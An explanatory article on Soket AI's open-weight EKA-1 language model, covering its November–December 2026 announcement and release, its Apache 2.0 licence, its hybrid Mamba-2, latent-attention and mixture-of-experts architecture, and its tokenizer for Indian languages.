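# EKA-1: Soket AI's Open Language Model Built under the IndiaAI Mission

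## What EKA-1 is and how it was released

EKA-1 is a large language model from Soket AI, a Bengaluru company registered as Soket Labs Technology and Research Private Limited. The IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's AI programme under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), funded and supported the work. The Mission announced the model on 3 November 2026, and Soket released it for anyone to download on 1 December.

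Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* describes a model for mathematics, code, reasoning and agentic use, built for Indian languages as well as English. In agentic use, a model plans and carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a program that runs the code it writes. EKA-1 has 26.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion-parameter models Soket hopes to build later.

Abhishek Upperwal, now the chief executive, founded Soket in 2019, according to Bipsiq's *Soket AI Raises $4 Million from Bajaj Finance and Pennant Technologies* (2026). According to Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026), EKA-1 is the first model in a series that the company calls Project EKA ("eka" is Sanskrit for "one"), and Soket is one of 12 organisations that the IndiaAI Mission chose to build foundation models. These are general-purpose models that others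 can adapt to their own work.

Early press coverage focused mostly on who had built the model and where it could run. Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026) is typical, with a headline that also mentions "airgapped" environments. "Sovereign" here roughly means that a country's own institutions build and control the model. EKA-1 was not the first Indian model of about this size with public weights, since Soket compares it with Sarvam-30B, from another Bengaluru company.

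### The basic terms

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often part of a word, that the model reads or writes as one unit. Given a passage, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

The probabilities come from a long calculation, and the parameters are the numbers in it that the model learns during training. They start out more or less random, so the early predictions do too. The training software feeds in a stretch of real text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It then repeats the process with more text. Soket's main training run covered 6.5 trillion tokens. Makhana Mornings warned its business readers in *India’s new AI models put language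 coverage and offline use in focus* (2026) that neither the parameter count nor the token count shows how good the answers are.

A model has open weights if anyone may download its learned parameters, also called weights, and run the model themselves. A downloaded copy keeps working whatever its maker does later. Users of a closed model send each request over the internet to the owner's servers, and the owner can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it.

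An air-gapped computer has no physical or logical connection to the internet or other outside networks. A bank or a defence laboratory might keep its most sensitive records on such machines. These machines can't reach a model hosted on outside servers, but they can run an open-weight model if a technician brings in the files on a drive and installs them. When Soket handed over the files therefore matters, because an institution can't install the model until it has them, either from a public site or privately from the company.

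### The announcement of 3 November

MeitY presented EKA-1 together with Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, two smaller models from the company ZenteiQ. The fullest account from that day is a dispatch by the news agency ANI, published by webindia123 as *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026).

S. Krishnan, the ministry's Secretary and most senior civil servant, promoted EKA-1 mainly for its ability to run in air-gapped environments. He said enterprise AI "thus far hasn't really taken off" in India, and that such models would make much more of it possible. He did not explain why, but presumably banks, hospitals and government offices hold back because they cannot let their data leave their own systems.

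This claim has some merit, but it applies to any open-weight model, since all of them can run behind an air gap on adequate hardware. Soket AI tested EKA-1 against seven open-weight models of similar size, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and an Indian bank could also install either of those on an isolated server. If Indian firms have been slow to adopt AI, a shortage of installable models can't be the whole explanation. Krishnan's other claim, that models like these strengthen India's strategic autonomy, fits the facts better. A foreign laboratory can stop publishing its weights or neglect Indian languages, and a country with its own model builders is less exposed to both risks.

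Krishnan also listed mathematics, coding, scientific research and cybersecurity as uses for the new models, and said the government would continue to support their development.

*IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026), an IANS wire story that draws on an official statement, reaches its total of two by counting the Dhīr pair as one model. It quotes Sudeep Shrivastava, IndiaAI's chief operating officer, who described a range from lightweight models for everyday devices to "robust powerhouses engineered for complex enterprise applications", the latter evidently a reference to EKA-1. It also quotes Upperwal, who said that his company had developed a model "specifically tailored to India's unique banking, financial services and cybersecurity landscape".

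Upperwal's description is hard to reconcile with the technical report, which presents EKA-1 as a general model for mathematics, code and reasoning. Its main tests cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, following instructions, code, mathematics and Indian languages, but nothing specific to banking or security. He may have meant that banks need exact calculation and working code, and that they can run the model on their own machines. Those would be reasonable grounds for choosing EKA-1, but that is a weaker claim than saying the model was tailored for banking.

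### How EKA-1 differs from Dhīr

Judging by their names, ZenteiQ's Dhīr models have about 2 and 5 billion parameters, so EKA-1 is roughly thirteen times the size of the smaller and five times the size of the larger. ZenteiQ wants its models to run offline on a phone, and webindia123 reports that they already do on the mobile hardware ZenteiQ has tested. Soket intends EKA-1 to run on an organisation's own servers, in a private cloud or in an air-gapped installation.

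ZenteiQ lists a compressed Dhīr 2B file of 1.21 GB. 中财网's *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026), a brief Chinese-language news item, gives 25 GB for EKA-1 and says the model can run on a MacBook with an M3 chip. The EKA-1 figure is about twenty times as large, but some of the difference comes from compression. The Dhīr file stores each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, while 25 GB for 26.3 billion parameters is nearly one byte each. Running either model takes more memory than the file size, as Makhana Mornings pointed out, because the software and the stored conversation also need room.

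EKA-1 supports more languages than Dhīr. IANS reports that it covers English and all 22 scheduled languages, which are those listed in India's constitution, while Dhīr supports English and ten Indian languages. Some coverage credits EKA-1 with far more, such as ANI's report that it supports "more than 100 Indian and international languages, as well as programming languages". That wording misleadingly suggests more than 100 human languages. The figure only makes sense if it includes programming languages, since Soket AI counts 39 natural languages and 100 programming languages in the text it collected for training.

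On its product page, as Makhana Mornings summarised it in early November, ZenteiQ described recall of facts without a source document as a weak area for its models, and recommended reference material and human review for any use with serious consequences. The company also disclosed that it had evaluated instruction-following only in English, so it had not yet shown that Dhīr follows instructions well in the ten Indian languages. Soket has published scores for EKA-1 on two Indian-language benchmarks, which provides more evidence of performance in those languages, though Soket did the testing itself.

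### What the public could use in November

The reports from 3 and 4 November are unclear about whether anyone outside Soket could obtain EKA-1. According to ANI, Krishnan said the models were already accessible to researchers, students, companies and the general public through AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's platform for sharing models and datasets. Taken literally, this means anyone could have obtained EKA-1 that evening.

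The rest of the evidence suggests that Soket had not released EKA-1's weights. According to IANS, the official statement said only that the models "can be made accessible" through platforms such as AIKosh. The ANI dispatch itself mentions a release of weights only by ZenteiQ, which was publishing Dhīr through AIKosh with technical documentation and evaluation tools. A day later, Makhana Mornings gave a file size for Dhīr 2B but only the announced specifications for EKA-1.

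Soket itself treats 3 November as the date of an announcement and presents the open weights as new in December, according to the press release summarised in Evertiq's *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India* (2026). Business Standard reports the same sequence and dates the launch of the open-weight version to Tuesday 1 December.

Most likely, the public could download Dhīr from early November but EKA-1 only from 1 December. Krishnan may have been speaking loosely about all three models when the files on offer were ZenteiQ's. EKA-1 could still have been available earlier in a more limited form, such as by request or through Soket Console, a developer platform the company launched shortly before December. Neither Business Standard nor Evertiq specifies whether the console offered EKA-1 then.

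For those four weeks, the Indian press used "released" to mean something different for each company. Outsiders probably had to wait to check Soket's figures on their own machines, but investors went ahead. On 18 November, Bajaj Finance, a large Indian lender, and Pennant Technologies, which it partly owns, announced that they were investing about $2 million each in Soket.

### The open weights and their licence

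Soket published the weights on the same day it announced a $27 million seed round (a company's first substantial outside investment). The IndiaAI Mission led the round, mostly with computing resources rather than cash, and Bajaj Finance and Pennant also took part.

Soket AI released EKA-1's post-trained checkpoint and tokenizer on Hugging Face, the site where most developers share models. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the model's parameters. This one is "post-trained" because Soket saved it after a further round of training on example answers, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, which the model needs to process any text. The company's abstract does not list the training text as part of the release. Outsiders can therefore run, test and retrain EKA-1, but they can't repeat the original training or inspect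 the text used for it.

According to two news reports, EKA-1 is released under the Apache 2.0 licence. আহমেদ (2026), writing in Bengali for a Bangladeshi news site, reported that the model is available under that licence on both Hugging Face and AIKosh. The Chinese item from 中财网 gives the same licence for the weights. Soket's abstract calls the model "open" without naming a licence. Both reports tie the licence to EKA-1 specifically, so this is not a mix-up with Dhīr, which has the same terms. However, both are secondhand and may go back to a single company announcement, so a firm planning to build a product on EKA-1 should read the licence file that comes with the weights.

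Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence in use for two decades, lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material, including commercially, without paying. Those who redistribute it must include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence also grants users the contributors' patent rights that cover the work, but anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses that grant. A bank could adapt EKA-1 to its own records without publishing the result. The licence provides no warranty, so the bank would have no claim under it against Soket if the model gave a wrong answer.

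In his December statement, Upperwal said the nation's autonomy will depend on its "ability to build and control its own intelligence". His co-founder Mayank Singh, a professor, called the release an early step on a long journey, according to Evertiq.

Business Standard went further than either of them and called EKA-1 the first such model that can finish a piece of work rather than only answer questions. On any ordinary reading, that is wrong, because many earlier models plan work, call tools and run code. Soket's technical report itself opens with the observation that people increasingly use language models as agents. Soket has not yet published agentic test results for EKA-1. It plans to add them, along with safety results, after a further stage of training that rewards the model's better attempts at tasks.

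## How the model is built

EKA-1 has 52 layers, and each token passes through all of them in order. Of these, 23 are Mamba-2 layers, 23 are Latent Mixture-of-Experts layers and 6 are Multi-Latent Attention layers. The Mamba-2 and attention layers bring in information from earlier in the text. The expert layers process each token on its own and hold most of the model's parameters.

Most language models still follow the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A Transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each attention layer keeps a record of every earlier token and rereads the whole record for every new one, so a long text needs more memory, and more time per token, than a short one. Soket wants EKA-1 to produce reasoning and tool-use traces tens of thousands of tokens long, where these demands are greatest.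 It therefore used attention in only six layers, shrank the record those six keep, and replaced every feed-forward layer with a set of experts.

### What a layer receives

Suppose a user gives EKA-1 a long loan agreement and asks for the interest rate, and the model has so far written "The interest rate is". After the last token, "is", the model should write a figure that appeared once in the agreement, perhaps 50,000 tokens earlier.

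The tokenizer converts "is" into its number in a vocabulary of about 256,000 entries, and the model uses that number to look up a vector, a list of numbers representing the token. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano has a very similar layout to EKA-1, so its published dimensions are a reasonable rough guide to EKA-1's. It uses 2,688 numbers per token, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

Each layer calculates a correction from the vector and adds it to that vector. After the last layer, the vector for "is" should contain enough information from the agreement to predict the right digit. A final matrix turns that vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

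### Mamba-2: a summary of fixed size

A Mamba-2 layer receives the current token's vector and a state, which is a block of numbers left over from all the earlier tokens. It updates the state and then reads from it:

new state = decay × old state + input

The decay is a number between 0 and 1. If it stays at 0.9, an input of 1 fades to about 0.35 after ten tokens and to almost nothing after a hundred. At 0.999, about 0.37 remains after a thousand. The layer computes a new decay from each token, so it can learn to keep the state through filler words and clear it when the subject changes.

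The state is divided among many "heads" that work side by side. For one head, the full calculation is roughly:

Hₜ = aₜHₜ₋₁ + xₜBₜᵀ

yₜ = HₜCₜ

Here H is the state, a is the decay, and x is the content to store. B works as an address for writing that content, and C as an address for reading. The layer derives a, x, B and C from the current token. In Nemotron 3 Nano, x has 64 numbers and B has 128, so each head's state is a 64 by 128 grid. The layer multiplies the output y by another matrix and adds the result to the token's vector as a correction.

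The state never grows, so the 60,000th token takes the same amount of computation as the sixth. The equation also captures the order of the tokens, because older inputs have decayed more, so the layer needs no separate information about position. During training, software can process a long passage in parallel instead of token by token. Tri Dao and Albert Gu, who published Mamba-2 in 2024, limited the decay to a single number per head, which lets graphics chips do most of this work as large matrix multiplications.

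The layer is weak at exact recall. When it processed the interest rate in the agreement, it added the figure to a state that already contained everything before it, and it has since added 50,000 more tokens. Items stay fully separate only if their addresses are at right angles to each other, and a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 such addresses. Beyond that, addresses overlap, and retrieving one item brings back traces of others. The model can be trained to reduce this interference by storing important tokens strongly and filler weakly, but the clause a user will ask about isn't known in advance.

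With 64 heads, each Mamba-2 layer in Nemotron 3 Nano has a state of 524,288 numbers. The vectors for a 60,000-token agreement contain about 161 million, roughly 300 times as many. A state of that size can hold the fact that the document is a loan agreement and the names of the parties, but it is unreliable for retrieving one particular digit.

### Latent attention: a short record of every token

The six attention layers are meant to find that digit. An ordinary attention layer computes three short vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "is" with the key of every earlier token by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the products. It then turns the results into weights that sum to one and outputs the weighted average of the earlier tokens' values. If the key for the interest rate matches the query far better than any other key, the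 output is almost exactly that token's value, however far back the token is.

This works because the layer stores each earlier token's keys and values separately in a cache. An ordinary layer with 8 key-value heads of width 128 stores 8 × 128 × 2 = 2,048 numbers per token.

Multi-Latent Attention, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024, reduces the data a model caches for each token. A learned matrix compresses the token's vector into a much smaller one, called the latent, and the layer caches only that. Two more matrices can expand the latent into the keys and values for all the heads. When the model is generating text, it doesn't need to expand the latent of each stored token. It can apply the key matrix to the query instead and compare the result directly with the latents, which is mathematically equivalent.

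Encoding position complicates this shortcut. Attention does not account for token order by itself, so EKA-1's attention layers use rotary embeddings, which rotate parts of the query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. This rotation prevents the key matrix from being moved over to the query. DeepSeek solves this by adding a small key that carries the position, which all the heads share and which is cached alongside the latent. EKA-1 caches 320 values per token in each attention layer. That would fit a latent of 256 values and a position key of 64, the size used in DeepSeek's models, but this split is a guess.

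Compression can also lose information. The model has to compute all the keys and values for a token from those few hundred numbers, so it can't recover anything the first matrix discards. Unlike in a Mamba-2 layer, though, the record for the interest rate remains separate from the record for the next clause. The model also has only six layers that can make such a lookup. That leaves few layers for a question that requires several lookups in sequence, such as from a defined term to its definition and then to a schedule, although the model can also write out intermediate steps and work from those.

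NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a few attention layers act as global "anchors" that move information over long distances, while layers that need less computation handle most of the processing. The report mistakenly attributes this choice to the "quadratic growth of the KV cache". The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, as NVIDIA's earlier white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) correctly says. The total work of comparing every token with every earlier one grows with the square of that length.

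### Latent experts: 6 out of 128

After a Mamba-2 or attention layer adds context to a token's vector, an expert layer processes that vector on its own. These layers probably hold much of what a model has learned about facts and language. Each of EKA-1's 23 expert layers contains 128 small networks, called experts, and a router that selects 6 of them for each token. The router learns its selections during training, along with the rest of the model. The experts do not divide neatly into subjects such as law or Hindi, and the selections often follow patterns that are hard to name.

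In a standard mixture of experts, the selected networks take in the token's full vector. EKA-1 uses LatentMoE, a variant from NVIDIA that Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, describe in this order:

1. The router calculates a score for each expert from the full vector and picks the highest.
2. A learned matrix compresses the vector to a smaller width, which in EKA-1 is half.
3. The selected experts process the compressed vector, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores.
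4. Another matrix expands the sum back to full width.

All the experts in a layer share the two matrices. Halving the width halves the size of every matrix inside an expert, as long as the expert's inner width stays the same.

This matters because moving numbers often takes longer than calculating with them. When few people are using a model at once, the chip spends most of its time fetching expert parameters from memory. Elango and colleagues calculated that on recent NVIDIA chips, each expert in Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model, would need a batch of at least 1,418 tokens before arithmetic became the bottleneck. A service with many users spreads the experts over many chips and has to send tokens between them, which took about nine times as long as the calculation in the same example. Narrower vectors reduce both delays, but a bank running EKA-1 on one server would mainly benefit from the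 faster fetching.

If the vector is compressed below some width, it can't hold the information the experts need, and quality collapses. EKA-1's compression to half width looks cautious, since NVIDIA compressed to a quarter in Nemotron 3 Super. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists the same halving for a far larger open model, which selects 8 experts from 384.

Elango and colleagues recommend using the savings to add more experts. If a designer halves the width, their default recipe doubles both the number of experts and the number that process each token, so a layer that used 6 of 128 experts per token would use 12 of 256. The amount of computation stays about the same, but the number of possible expert combinations rises from about 5.4 billion to more than 10²⁰. Soket settled on 6 of 128 at half width, the same numbers that Nemotron 3 Nano uses at full width. Compared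 with Nano, EKA-1 therefore has the compression but not the extra experts, which NVIDIA considers the main benefit. Soket may have used the savings elsewhere, for instance to give each expert a larger inner width.

NVIDIA's evidence for latent experts is fairly strong. Elango and colleagues trained models of up to 95 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, and found that latent experts were more accurate than standard experts for the same computing resources. In *Think Smart About Sparse Compute*, a plainer account of the work, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues estimated that the two shared matrices add about 9% to the computation of a trillion-parameter model, and projected that a standard design would need 350 billion more parameters to match its accuracy. But the trillion-parameter figures are projections, and the recommended recipe includes the extra experts, so we can't assume that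 EKA-1 gets the same gain.

### Keeping the experts busy

Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it even more. The remaining experts take up memory but contribute little.

The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that training adds whenever the load is uneven. It changes the training objective, so part of each adjustment to the model goes towards spreading tokens evenly, even where an uneven choice would predict the text better.

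EKA-1 balances its experts without an auxiliary loss. The usual way to do this, which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, is to give each expert an adjustable bonus that the router adds to its score. After each batch, the training software slightly lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. Suppose expert A scores 0.62 for a token and expert B scores 0.60, but A has been overloaded and has a bonus of −0.03, while B's bonus is zero. The router compares 0.59 with 0.60 and picks B. The bonus affects only this selection. The weight given to B's output still depends on its original score of 0.60, so the balancing doesn't distort how the experts' outputs are combined.

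Elango and colleagues at NVIDIA combined DeepSeek's method with a small auxiliary balancing loss, and the company's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also lists a small balancing loss for both of its models. One reason to keep this loss is that the bonuses even out the load over many batches, but most of a single document's tokens can still go to the same few experts.

Uneven loads cause practical problems in large training runs. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes a system that gave each expert a fixed capacity and discarded any assignments that did not fit. The system dropped 3.4% of assignments in the main run for the same open model that Dial describes.

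### Why only 3.6 billion parameters are active

The router leaves 122 of the 128 experts in each layer idle for any given token, and this accounts for the gap between EKA-1's total of 26.3 billion parameters and the 3.6 billion or so that are active. Two equations give a rough breakdown. Let R be the parameters in all the experts that the router chooses from, and F everything else, which every token uses:

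R + F = 26.3 billion

(6 ÷ 128) × R + F = 3.6 billion

Soket's total and active parameter counts imply that about 23.8 billion parameters are in the experts and 2.5 billion are elsewhere, in the Mamba-2 and attention layers, the routers, the shared matrices and the vocabulary. Each token uses 6/128 of the expert parameters, about 1.1 billion, plus the other 2.5 billion. This split is approximate because Soket rounds both counts and companies differ on whether to count the vocabulary as active.

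The 23 layers contain 2,944 experts in total, so each expert has about 8 million parameters. A token goes through 138 of them. By the same calculation, a Nemotron 3 Nano expert has about 10 million parameters. If EKA-1's main vectors are as long as Nano's, halving only the experts' input would have reduced this to 5 million. EKA-1's 8 million suggests that Soket did enlarge the experts in some other way.

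Wojdyla notes that this design lets the total number of parameters grow without a proportional rise in the computation for each token. The machine still needs enough memory to hold all 26.3 billion parameters, because the next token may be routed to any of the experts.

The saving in memory traffic also shrinks as more people use the model at once. One token needs under 5% of a layer's experts. If 100 users each generate a token in the same step, and the router spreads its selections evenly, those tokens together need about 99% of the experts. The chip then has to fetch almost the entire layer, although it fetches each expert only once for all the users who need it.

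### The memory sum

Besides its parameters, a model needs memory for each text that it is working on. For EKA-1, this consists of the attention layers' cache and the Mamba-2 layers' state. Soket AI gives the total as about 0.26 GiB for a sequence of 64K tokens, which is 65,536. (A GiB, or gibibyte, is about 1.07 billion bytes.)

The cache comes to:

320 values × 6 layers × 65,536 tokens × 2 bytes = 251,658,240 bytes, or about 0.23 GiB

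The Mamba-2 state probably accounts for most of the rest. If each layer's state is the same size as in Nemotron 3 Nano, the sum is:

524,288 values × 23 layers × 2 bytes = 24,117,248 bytes, or about 0.02 GiB

Before rounding, the fixed state and the cache add up to 0.257 GiB, which matches Soket's figure. By these numbers, the fixed state takes more memory than the cache until a text reaches about 6,300 tokens.

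An ordinary Transformer with 48 attention layers, each with 8 key-value heads of width 128, needs far more:

2,048 values × 48 layers × 65,536 tokens × 2 bytes = 12 GiB

That is about 46 times EKA-1's total, but the comparison overstates EKA-1's saving a little. A 48-layer Transformer usually has 48 attention layers and 48 feed-forward layers, with each pair counted as one layer. EKA-1 counts its expert layers separately, so only 29 of its 52 layers handle earlier text. If all 29 used ordinary attention of the same width, the cache would take 7.25 GiB. Replacing 23 of them with Mamba-2 shrinks the cache nearly fivefold, to 1.5 GiB. Latent compression then shrinks it just over sixfold, to 0.23 GiB, so the two changes contribute about equally.

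For a single user, the smaller cache mainly makes generation faster. Generating one token requires reading about 3.6 billion active parameters, or 6.7 GiB at two bytes each. EKA-1's cache adds only a quarter of a GiB to that, whereas a 12 GiB cache would nearly triple the amount read. On a shared server, the savings in memory matter more, because users share the parameters but not the caches. The caches for a hundred full-length texts would take about 26 GiB in EKA-1, compared with 1,200 GiB in the 48-layer Transformer, which is well beyond the memory of a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips.

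### Where the design comes from

Soket acknowledges that other researchers had already studied each component of EKA-1, including its training methods. Mamba-2 comes from Dao and Gu, then at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon. Latent attention and the use of many small experts come from DeepSeek, and latent experts come from NVIDIA.

EKA-1's overall layout is also close to that of Nemotron 3 Nano. NVIDIA lists 52 layers for Nano, with 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 expert layers and 6 attention layers. EKA-1 has the same number of each type, and it also selects 6 experts from 128. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since Nano came out in December 2025 and Soket compared EKA-1 with it.

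| | EKA-1 | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total layers | 52 | 52 | 88 |
| Mamba-2 / expert / attention layers | 23 / 23 / 6 | 23 / 23 / 6 | 40 / 40 / 8 |
| Type of attention | Latent | Grouped-query | Grouped-query |
| Values cached per token in each attention layer | 320 | 512 | 512 |
| Cache for 65,536 tokens, at 2 bytes per value | 0.23 GiB | 0.38 GiB | 0.50 GiB |
| Width at which the chosen experts work | Half | Full | Quarter |
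| Experts chosen per token | 6 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 22 of 512 |
| Total parameters | 26.3 billion | 31.6 billion | 120.6 billion |
| Active parameters | About 3.6 billion | 3.6 billion | 12.7 billion |

EKA-1 differs from Nano mainly in its attention and its experts. Nano uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares one set of keys and values. Its 32 query heads form only two groups, so its cache is already small. EKA-1's latent attention saves about another 0.14 GiB on a text of 64K tokens, a modest amount for one user. It also lets each query head have its own keys and values, expanded from a common latent.

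The two models also handle position differently. NVIDIA leaves position information out of Nano's attention layers and relies on the Mamba-2 layers for order. Soket kept rotary embeddings in EKA-1's six attention layers, so it had to adjust them when it extended the model to longer texts. Nano supports up to a million tokens and EKA-1 supports 64K, a difference that depends on the length of the training texts as well as the design.

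Earlier hybrids of this type also used latent experts. Elango and colleagues tested them in a 52-layer model with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 24 expert layers and 4 attention layers, and NVIDIA then used them in Nemotron 3 Super. Compared with NVIDIA's models, the clearest architectural change in EKA-1 is therefore the use of DeepSeek's attention instead of grouped-query attention.

Soket says its contribution was to combine the components in a single stack, tune the combination at scale, and pair it with a tokenizer and training data designed for Indian languages, code and mathematics. That is a fair description, and EKA-1 differs most from NVIDIA's models in its tokenizer and training data.

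The government's platform, AIKosh, describes the model as "built from scratch". That is reasonable for the parameters, which Soket itself trained on 6.5 trillion tokens. Although the model shares a layout with Nano, Soket couldn't simply have loaded Nano's parameters and continued training, because the attention and expert matrices have different shapes and the tokenizer is different. Applied to the architecture, however, the description goes further than Soket's own claims.

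## How it reads and writes Indian languages

Each additional token takes computation and counts towards EKA-1's limit of 64K tokens. A language that needs three times as many tokens as English for the same content is therefore slower and more expensive to use, however well the model performs in it. Soket built a new tokenizer to narrow that gap for Indian languages.

### Why Indian scripts break into pieces

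Computers usually store text in the UTF-8 encoding, which uses one byte for an English letter and three for a character in Devanagari, Tamil and most other Indian scripts. A tokenizer's vocabulary contains the pieces that were common in the text its makers collected. If most of that text was English, the vocabulary has thousands of whole English words but few pieces of Hindi or Tamil. The tokenizer splits text that its vocabulary doesn't cover into single characters or even single bytes.

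The Hindi for "interest rate" is ब्याज दर (*byāj dar*). Each word of the English phrase is normally one token. The Hindi phrase has seven characters and a space, because Devanagari encodes vowel signs, and the mark that joins two consonants, as separate characters. Depending on the vocabulary, it can take anything from 2 tokens to 22:

| What the vocabulary contains | How the phrase splits | Tokens |
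|---|---|---|
| Both words | ब्याज, दर | 2 |
| Single Devanagari characters | ब, ्, य, ा, ज, space, द, र | 8 |
| No Devanagari at all | Three bytes for each character, plus the space | 22 |

More Hindi text doesn't always fix this. Most tokenizers first cut text into chunks, and no token can span two chunks. OpenAI's 2019 rule for GPT-2 treats Devanagari vowel signs as non-letters, as Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam point out in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026). The rule cuts ब्याज into five chunks, so the word takes at least five tokens whatever the vocabulary contains.

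Pramod (2026) measured an extreme case in *Efficiency Measured in English*. TinyLlama, a small open model whose vocabulary is mostly English, needed 1.34 tokens per word in Latin script and 22.6 per word in Kannada. Its context window of 2,048 tokens therefore holds about 1,528 English words but only 91 Kannada ones. The software gives no warning when it splits words into this many tokens, because bytes can represent any text.

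Newer tokenizers do better, but unevenly. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) tested nine public tokenizers on 2,009 sentences professionally translated into many languages. Hindi took 4.43 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but 1.31 times as many with that of Sarvam-105B, a larger relative of Sarvam-30B. At those ratios, a 64K window filled with Hindi holds the equivalent of about 14,800 tokens of English text with Qwen2.5's tokenizer, or about 50,000 with Sarvam-105B's.

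When a provider charges by the token, the user pays for the extra tokens. Arimbur and colleagues estimated that a customer-support bot handling 100,000 chats on OpenAI's GPT-4o would cost about 56,600 rupees a month in English, 89,100 in Hindi and 283,600 in Odia. If an organisation runs EKA-1 on its own server, the extra tokens use more machine time instead.

This also makes training less efficient. With a fixed number of training tokens, a developer can cover only a quarter as much Hindi if each sentence takes four times as many tokens. The model also learns little from many of those tokens. In the 22-token version of ब्याज दर, the first byte of every Devanagari character is the same, and the second has only two possible values. About two thirds of the model's predictions are therefore for bytes it can nearly always guess, and it learns about Hindi mainly from the rest.

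### How a unigram tokenizer is built

EKA-1 uses a unigram tokenizer, which Taku Kudo of Google introduced in 2018. The more common method, byte-pair encoding, works from the bottom up, starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new piece. The unigram method works from the top down. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (Karthika, Brahma and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for 17 Indian languages.

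The software begins with far more pieces than it will keep, perhaps a million strings that occur often in the training text. It gives each piece a probability and scores a way of splitting a word by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces:

P(split) = p(piece 1) × p(piece 2) × …

Suppose the whole word ब्याज has a probability of 1 in 10,000, while its fragments ब्या and ज have probabilities of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500. The fragments' probabilities multiply to 1 in a million, so the single piece is 100 times more probable than the split. The software splits the whole text in this way, re-estimates the probabilities from how often it used each piece, and repeats until they settle.

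The software then prunes the vocabulary. It scores each piece by estimating how much less probable the whole text would become without it. The score adds up these losses as base-10 logarithms, so a hundredfold drop counts as 2. If deleting ब्याज would make each of its 5,000 occurrences a hundred times less probable, it scores 10,000. The fragment ्याज also occurs in प्याज (*pyāj*, "onion"), but if the vocabulary contains both whole words, the software hardly ever uses the fragment, so it scores almost zero. The software removes the lowest-scoring pieces, recalculates the probabilities and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. It normally keeps all the single characters so that it can still spell out rare words.

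Useful pieces are often smaller than a word, particularly in Tamil, which adds suffixes where English uses separate words. *Technical Research Gnani.ai SLM / Tokeniser* gives the example வாடிக்கையாளர்களுக்கு, "to the customers". Some developers add whole Indian words to an existing vocabulary. If they add the base form of this word but not this form, the tokenizer splits it into its 20 characters. A tokenizer trained on Tamil can split it into just two pieces, வாடிக்கையாளர் ("customer") and களுக்கு (the plural and "to").

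### Choosing from more than 200 candidates

Fertility is the usual measure of a tokenizer's efficiency:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word, where a word is any text between spaces. For ब्याज दर, the fertility is 1 if each word is one token and 11 if the phrase is split into 22 single-byte tokens. Lower is better, but only when comparing tokenizers on the same text. *BHARATI* (2026) reports a fertility of 1.04 in Hindi and 2.62 in Tamil for the same tokenizer. Much of that gap is due to Tamil's longer words.

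Soket AI trained more than 200 candidate tokenizers and chose one by its fertility on text it had not used to build them. That text covered Indian languages, English, other regional languages, code and mathematics. The chosen tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

Fertility can be misleading if nobody checks what the tokens contain. Pramod found that mBERT, an older multilingual model from Google, scored an excellent 1.10 on Odia because it replaced nearly every word with a single "unknown" marker, which destroyed the text. Fertility also does not always distinguish between two methods. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning up text before tokenizing it, and both had an average fertility of 2.1823.

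Soket trained EKA-1's tokenizer on all its languages together, along with code and mathematics. For an earlier model, it had trained a separate tokenizer for each language and then merged them. Upperwal told Analytics India Magazine at the time that in mixed text "the dominant language is best compressed", at the expense of the others. Joint training can avoid that if the developer limits the share of English, but the languages still share one vocabulary, so adding tokens for some leaves fewer for the rest. Arimbur and colleagues tripled the training text for 44 languages on which their tokenizer trailed GPT-4o's. The retrained tokenizer overtook GPT-4o's on 33 more languages but fell behind on 8 where it had led, and its lead on Indian languages shrank.

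### How much it saves

On the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, Soket AI reports 5% fewer tokens than Sarvam-105B and 69% fewer than Qwen3. A 69% saving means that EKA-1 uses 31% of Qwen3's tokens, so text that takes 1,000 tokens in EKA-1 takes:

1,000 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 3,200 tokens in Qwen3

The same text takes about 1,050 tokens in Sarvam-105B. Soket found EKA-1's tokenizer the most efficient of those it compared on mathematics. It was within about 3% of the best on English and 5% on code, a small loss in exchange for the gain in Indian languages.

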